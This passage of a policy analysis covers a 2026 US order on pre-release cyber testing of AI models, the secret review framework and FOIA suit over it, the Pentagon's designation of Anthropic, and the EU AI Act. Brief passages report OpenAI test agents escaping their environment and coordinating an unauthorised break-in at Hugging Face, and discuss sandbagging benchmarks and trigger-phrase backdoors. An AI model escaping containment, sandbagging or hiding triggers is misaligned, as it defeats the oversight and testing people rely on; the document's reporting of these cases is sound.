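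A participating developer can ask officials whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. For example, if a company plans to give a model to several banks on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September. Trump set no period between the banks' access and the public's, so the total delay before public release may be much longer than 30 days.

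Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give defenders the best tools before attackers have them. A bank or an electricity company with a few weeks' head start could find and repair flaws in its own systems. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of access to covered models. These organisations could rarely afford to find such flaws themselves.

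The last clause of section 3 bars interpreting the section as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The clause limits only that section, so it does not stop the government from using other laws, such as export controls, to keep a model off the market.

Because the benchmark covers only cyber capability, a model that hacks poorly but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall below the threshold. Biden's reporting requirement also covered biological dangers. Other offices can still test for them, but a poor result would not make a model "covered" under the new order. The benchmark does not cover discrimination or fraud either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security, although it also finds that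 some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

Testing a model's hacking skill also differs from testing whether it will use that skill without permission. In July 2026, AI models undergoing internal tests at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials might have learned from a high score on a cyber benchmark that the models were capable of this, but the score could not have shown that they would do it.

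Trump assigned no new money to the new duties, so agencies have to use what Congress has already given them. The Congressional Research Service could not say how they would pay for the work.

### A framework that only some companies could read

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with company staff, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Trump's order had not required the government to publish the framework, but it used the word "classified" only for the benchmark.

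Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. According to the Axios *Scoop* (2026), officials defined a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. During the review, which would involve officials from several agencies, companies would limit their own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense, since an early version may lack both the abilities and the safeguards of the finished product.

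The framework excluded open models, and officials said it should not be read as restricting them after release. A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. The exclusion is a serious gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals, because a developer cannot recall an open model or stop users from removing its safeguards. But many open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to join an American review.

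Smaller American developers had a different complaint. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A small developer could therefore be planning a product without knowing whether its rivals' customers would get similar technology first.

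More than a month later, even companies taking part in the process had basic questions. A September *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported that the framework had no standard for telling the public about serious incidents. Sources also did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model, or exactly what "covered" meant. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling developers that they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

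### How voluntary the review is

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the review is voluntary in name only. He cites events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which led the company to suspend two of its models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked for a limited release. The government approved a broad launch in July.

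Government records support part of this account. In emails and letters, the first dated 25 June, officials told AI companies which partners could use a covered model before release. They finished the framework more than five weeks after the first message, so they were deciding who could use new models before they had settled the written rules for doing so.

The records cannot show why companies agreed. OpenAI may have feared being treated as Anthropic was, but it also sells to the government and may have considered the request reasonable. Conner accepts that the measures against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken them. He objects mainly that no statute set out the power, its limits or a way to challenge it in court.

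The Congressional Research Service had worried that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join or if a month was too short to find the danger. By August the largest developers had evidently joined, which made the scheme more useful but also made it harder for any one of them to leave.

The audience for this security claim was a few companies, whose consent the administration got in private meetings. It did not need a vote in Congress. A voluntary test is not in itself an extraordinary measure, but if a company cannot safely refuse, the government has gained control over when people may use new software, and it has done so without what Roe calls formal support from Congress.

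### What CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI had been expanding shortly before the order. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

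A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The *Journal* linked the pause to fears that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not confirm or deny the pause and said that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s report.

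Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and other Chinese models had warned American businesses about unsafe products. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure. He wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, with each doing what it does best.

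CAISI has still published some work. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its hacking ability similar to that of an American model released in February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a joint study with the British institute, followed six days later and covered another Chinese model. NIST's list also includes advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is open for public comment until February 2027. The agency also released an evaluation platform in July and a chemistry benchmark in October.

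The centre has published some research since June, so the press claim in November that it "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Its main reports on particular models in that period have concerned Chinese ones, with American models included mostly for comparison. In the Kimi study, for example, the testers simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. The summary did not name the companies that made those American models.

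There are practical reasons for the difference. Anyone can obtain an open Chinese model, so CAISI doesn't need the developer's cooperation and hasn't promised it confidentiality. American companies provide unreleased models on agreed terms. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had no provision for public results either, so most of the 40 evaluations were probably never going to be published. CAISI already published little about American models, and the pause in June seems to have made this an instruction.

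Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision to keep the framework private disappointing. Senators asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also wanted Congress to write the rules into law and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

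The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) included both Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They wrote that public discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China. Like Budd and the senators, they accepted that powerful models are a security matter and disputed only the secrecy.

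### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group sent requests to four agencies on 7 August. Ten days later, Cairncross's office replied that it had too few resources to respond within the usual 20 days, according to Protect Democracy's declaration to the court (2026).

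Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that delay would make the records useless, because companies released new models every few weeks and the government applied its unseen rules each time. The group wanted the framework's text, the names of participants, an account of how officials chose trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under another part of Trump's order.

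The White House science office's first response came quickly, but officials had blacked out almost everything of substance in its 132 pages, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of this reply. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused despite the September agreement.

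The reply came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for keeping it back.

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

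Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. In the letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security" if the records were released. This is hard to reconcile with an August statement to Axios, in which a White House official said that the framework's being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

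Perhaps the official was wrong, or the final text includes details from the classified benchmark. Officials may also have classified the document later. American rules allow this even after someone has requested the document, if a senior official takes responsibility for the decision. The government would then have to explain how it had shown the text to company staff in August.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Congress wanted companies to be able to report attacks they had found without their reports becoming public. That purpose fits a technical warning from a bank much better than seven pages of rules that the government wrote itself.

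Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that comes from outside the government. Officials said they had drawn the names of trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence. This is a stronger ground, because companies normally keep such lists private and criminals might use them to find out which hospitals and utilities are using a new model to look for security flaws in their systems. But the emails record which customers officials approved, which is a government decision as well as a company secret. A summary of the approval criteria without names would protect most of the same interests.

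Exemption 5 protects internal discussions and legal advice that the government could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It suits the draft order, which included exchanges with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but suits the finished framework less well. The privilege for internal debate is meant to let officials give frank advice before a decision, and courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide the rules they actually apply. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed his own request in August and argued that these agencies could not claim executive privilege, but in October the government claimed a privilege for presidential communications.

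In the list of records, the government answered Protect Democracy's request for the legal authority behind the framework by pointing to the draft order from May. Nobody outside the government may read that draft, so it doesn't identify a public legal basis. The list also includes no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, so either no such document exists in the form requested or the search missed it.

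As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions. A judge may read the pages in private and order the government to release some or all of them, but American courts usually give officials who cite national security a lot of latitude.

### What a secret benchmark gains and loses

The best argument for secrecy is that a developer who knew the test's tasks could train its model to get a misleading score. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model becomes covered if it completes 60. A developer could train its model to fail 41 of them and avoid a month's delay, while the model remained just as good at hacking everything else. Another developer might want the prestige of a covered model and train its model on those tasks so that it passes.

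The tasks themselves can also be dangerous to publish. A realistic test might use an unfixed flaw in hospital software, and publishing it would tell attackers where to look. Even a list of the abilities that officials fear most could help a criminal choose a model. These dangers are specific to tests of what a model can do for an attacker, and publishing a test for racial bias in hiring, for example, would hardly create the same risk.

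Cybersecurity researchers do publish useful benchmarks, however. For the Kimi study, the British and American testers used ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 cases, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. Because the flaws are already known, a model's training data may include descriptions of them, which could make the model seem more capable than it is.

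Openness about methods also lets readers judge how far to trust a result. The testers said Kimi K3's overall cyber score was less certain than other models' scores because it came from this single benchmark. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Their simulated company network had no defenders, so Kimi K3's one complete success in ten attempts is little evidence of how it would do against a well-guarded bank. When a benchmark is classified, outside experts who might notice a similar weakness can't examine the test.

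The usual way to catch errors in a test is to have someone else repeat it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. Dangerous models will pass without review if the threshold is too high, and companies will lose a month over harmless ones if it is too low. Either way, the people best placed to discover the mistake are those who made it, and they have an obvious reason not to look closely. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems as part of its work, so it may value a model that hacks well as a tool and not see it only as a danger.

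Liu proposes keeping the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would choose outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which are nonprofit bodies that already do secret technical work for the government. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on money from the developers whose models they would examine. The assessors would review the evaluation, and government agencies would still make the final decision. Federal agencies use a similar arrangement to approve cloud computing services. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a water company, for example, could find out whether it qualified.

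This would address many of the possible technical errors and take a modest amount of time. It would do less about institutional loyalty. The research centres are independent of AI companies, but several rely on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor who repeatedly told the NSA that its threshold was wrong would be criticising an important customer. Adding an assessor with no defence contracts, or giving a congressional committee access to the disagreements, would do more to address the loyalty problem.

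Secrecy about procedures is much harder to defend. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy largely agrees. Officials have replied that the framework raises national security concerns and is still changing. Agencies regularly publish drafts and revised guidance, as NIST did with its guide to measuring AI's help to users, although a document that changes often is awkward to publish.

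Protect Democracy also points to the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, about six weeks after it happened, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. These publications show that a company can reveal a great deal about a serious cyber incident without waiting years. They are weaker evidence against keeping a benchmark secret, because a break-in, unlike a benchmark, does not need to be reused as a test.

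Hidden rules also make favouritism possible. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened. But under the present arrangement, an applicant could be rejected without knowing the criteria, and voters would not know that anyone had applied.

### A small centre near the White House

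CAISI would be an obvious body to explain the government's tests to the public, but it is poorly placed to insist on it. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still acting director. The centre had meanwhile become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

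ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that political staff could soften a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others believe that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be right, since an office that depends on the president's favour has a reason to avoid losing it.

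The informal line would matter less if the centre's findings were public, because outsiders could compare them with what officials did next, or if Congress had defined the centre's duties and protected its director. Currently, a few officials can change who sees a test result without amending a rule or explaining themselves in public. The CAISI pause that the *Journal* reported, for example, needed only an instruction from one office to another. Bigo's work on security professionals describes this kind of change better than the theory of dramatic speeches does.

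The administration has promised some outside checks on AI companies. On 29 September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

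An auditor could catch problems that a hacking benchmark would miss, such as a badly secured test environment like the one OpenAI's models escaped. But the companies will hire the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. The auditors will examine the companies' conduct, but not the NSA's threshold or the choice of trusted partners. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

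## The US government's security measures against Anthropic

Three months before President Trump's June order on testing AI models, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, a risk to national security. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts examined the Pentagon's claim under two similar laws, with one court rejecting it and the other accepting it.

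### Two limits in a contract

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but the terms always ruled out the two uses later in dispute. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

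That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal attacks on its own. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. For instance, agencies can already buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn it into detailed profiles of millions of people.

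Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

News reports date the designation to either February or March because Hegseth announced it in February but didn't formally make it until March. According to the court papers, Trump posted an order on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day.

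### What a "supply chain risk" means in law

Congress passed the older of the two laws in 2010 because it feared that global suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. A typical case would be a foreign-made network switch with a hidden function that lets a spy agency turn it off. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the people to guard against as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018 Congress gave the heads of federal agencies a similar power with a wider definition. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic.

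| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
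| Court that hears challenges | Federal district court | Court of appeals in the District of Columbia |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld it 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The last two rows show why Anthropic had to sue twice, as *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains.

A designation lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from a company and stop contractors from using its products in certain work for the military. Hegseth went further in his post, declaring that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". A contractor that makes aircraft would have had to stop using Claude even to answer questions from airlines. At a hearing on 24 March, a government lawyer said the post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that more than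 13 million people had read the post by then.

Agencies with little connection to defence, including the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, acted on Trump's post within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about doing business with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin had suspended the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what they would have cost.

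### The government's argument about emergencies

The Pentagon said it could not allow a private company to dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued in a four-page memo that contract terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He later told the court that in December, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. For example, if drones attacked a base at night, officers who wanted Claude to direct the defences might first have to reach an Anthropic executive by phone.

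Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael still concluded that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war if it believed soldiers had crossed its limits.

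This argument is persuasive about who makes military decisions, because elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces fight and a software company does not. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in an April post quoted by MeriTalk. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But an unacceptable contract term is normally a reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. To call Anthropic a likely saboteur, the government needed evidence that the company was able and inclined to commit sabotage.

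### The evidence before Judge Lin

On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. The order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February but still allowed the Pentagon to switch to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). She wrote that if the concern was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

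Lin started with the government's own records. The only analysis behind the designation was Michael's memo, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The 2010 law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but none discussed any less intrusive measures.

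The technical claim also failed. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence. To alter Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The testers use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and of people.

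Government lawyers then shifted their argument to future versions of Anthropic's models. In July they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Testing and red teaming do have this limit. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a rare phrase appears, and testers who never typed the phrase would probably miss the change. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

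Lin found that officials had not behaved as if they believed this. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that the company was essential to national security.

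Some of this is less contradictory than Lin suggests. An army can need a product and distrust its supplier, and supply chain security matters most when both are true. Using Mythos to look for software flaws also differs from relying on Claude in battle, where a sudden refusal could kill people. Michael's email is much harder to explain, because under a signed contract Anthropic, the supposed saboteur, would still have been training the Pentagon's models.

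Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's post had accused it of arrogance. She held that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for speech, and that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She based the second holding partly on a ruling nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

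### The appeals court accepts the claim

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic continued after it lost in Lin's court. "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," Michael posted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the second designation, because only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, could review action under the 2018 law.

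In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Its final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), also went against the company.

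Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. Lin described only one such episode, in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

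Katsas was also not persuaded by Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch. He reasoned that the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Lin had stressed that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version. Both descriptions are accurate. The Pentagon can protect itself from a hidden change it detects by rejecting the update, but that may leave it with an old model during a war.

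The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition, so the two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, but they conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. He also thought the lack of advance notice had done no harm in the end, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's reasons, replied to them and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

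Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and requires deception. On her reading, an honest contract restriction would not count as manipulation. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The technology industry association CCIA raised a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

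Henderson's worry seems justified, because the majority's reading has few obvious limits. Anthropic also trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, and that too denies the user a function. A secretary would still have to find in writing that excluding the company was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. But the second finding is easy to make, because the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay of examining each use of Claude.

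On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling rejected the wider bans, which covered other agencies and contractors' private business.

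### Judges as an audience

In securitization theory, Trump and Hegseth would be the securitizing actors. They said that Anthropic endangered soldiers' lives, and they demanded measures that went beyond any ordinary procurement decision. Judges blocked the most extraordinary measure, a boycott by contractors that the government conceded had no basis in statute. They accepted a milder one, an exclusion for which Congress had already written a law.

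The wording of the two statutes mattered more than the force of the speeches. The law about adversaries required the government to show some reason to expect sabotage, while the law about "any person" required it to show only that Anthropic controlled how its product behaved, which no one disputed. Congress had settled much of the argument through this wording years before Hegseth made his claim. A theory that focuses on speakers and their audiences can easily miss the effect of the wording.

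Roe's distinction between moral and formal support also applies here. The government needed the votes of only two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit case. Fifteen groups of outsiders filed briefs for Anthropic, including former service secretaries, former national security officials, Catholic theologians, the ACLU, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One person, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed for the government. People choose whether to file such briefs, so the filers are not a representative sample of opinion, but many of those who supported Anthropic had spent their careers in defence and cared about security.

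The limit on surveillance was meant to protect civil rights, but Michael's memo treated it as part of the danger. He argued that terms going beyond the law met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Yet Biden's officials had banned the use of AI to track people solely for exercising their rights, and had presented this related limit as a way to manage risk. Their ban was still in force at the time. The main difference was who set the limit. The government has a fair point there, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But the remedy for an unwanted private limit is to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many.

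The lawsuits also made new evidence public. Even Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government then filed the whole record on the public docket, including Michael's memo, months of emails and the letters to Congress. The 2010 law lets the Pentagon limit disclosure in some cases, but the government offered no evidence that secrecy had prevented it from warning the company. Anyone can now compare the government's reasons with its conduct, which is not yet possible for the framework on testing models before release.

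### The June order on foreign users

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its power to control exports of sensitive technology to tell Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently warned the bureau of a loophole that foreign adversaries might exploit in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. This was a different concern from February's, when officials had feared that Claude, the models' predecessor, might refuse American soldiers.

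Export law often depends on nationality, since sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. It is less obvious that answering a foreigner's questions through a chatbot should count, because the user receives the answers but never the model. Nationality is also a poor guide to who poses the stated danger. The order shut out a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software but not an American criminal. Anthropic suspended both models, probably in part because a company cannot easily check every chatbot user's citizenship.

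The concern was plausible. Attackers can exploit a flaw in a safeguard for as long as access stays open, and the government's classified testing process did not yet exist. A short suspension while the developer repaired the flaw would be a reasonable precaution. The Brennan Center's analysis, published four days after the order, gives no end date or condition for lifting the order.

Anthropic would have had a harder time challenging this order than the Pentagon's. The 2018 export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets companies challenge federal agencies' decisions, although constitutional claims remain possible. Several of Lin's findings rested on that general law, including the one about the missing discussion of less intrusive measures. The Brennan Center notes that the order raised questions about whether the quarrel with the Pentagon had played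 a part. Allies of the administration denied that it had.

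## How the EU AI Act and its code of practice rank risks

Britain and the United States assigned AI security and AI discrimination to different offices, while the European Union covered both in one statute, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which Parliament passed by 523 votes to 46. The Act does not rank one above the other, but experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, later did so for the most advanced models, in a voluntary code of practice that Parliament never voted on.

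### Faulty lifts and faulty hiring software

EU product law works in much the same way for lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators set broad requirements, standards bodies turn these into technical specifications, and the manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements before selling it. National market surveillance authorities can test products and order dangerous ones off the market. The AI Act applies this method to AI and adds that products must not endanger fundamental rights. It therefore treats a program that marks down women when ranking job applicants as a faulty product, much as EU law treats a lift with a weak cable.

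This helps applicants, because the developer has to look for the fault before anyone applies for a job. But engineers can't measure how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable the way they can measure the load at which a cable snaps. That is a legal and political question, and the people who write technical standards often work for industry.

The AI Act has banned a few practices since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or to build face databases by scraping pictures from the internet. Employers may not use it to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may search for faces in live video of public places only in narrow circumstances.

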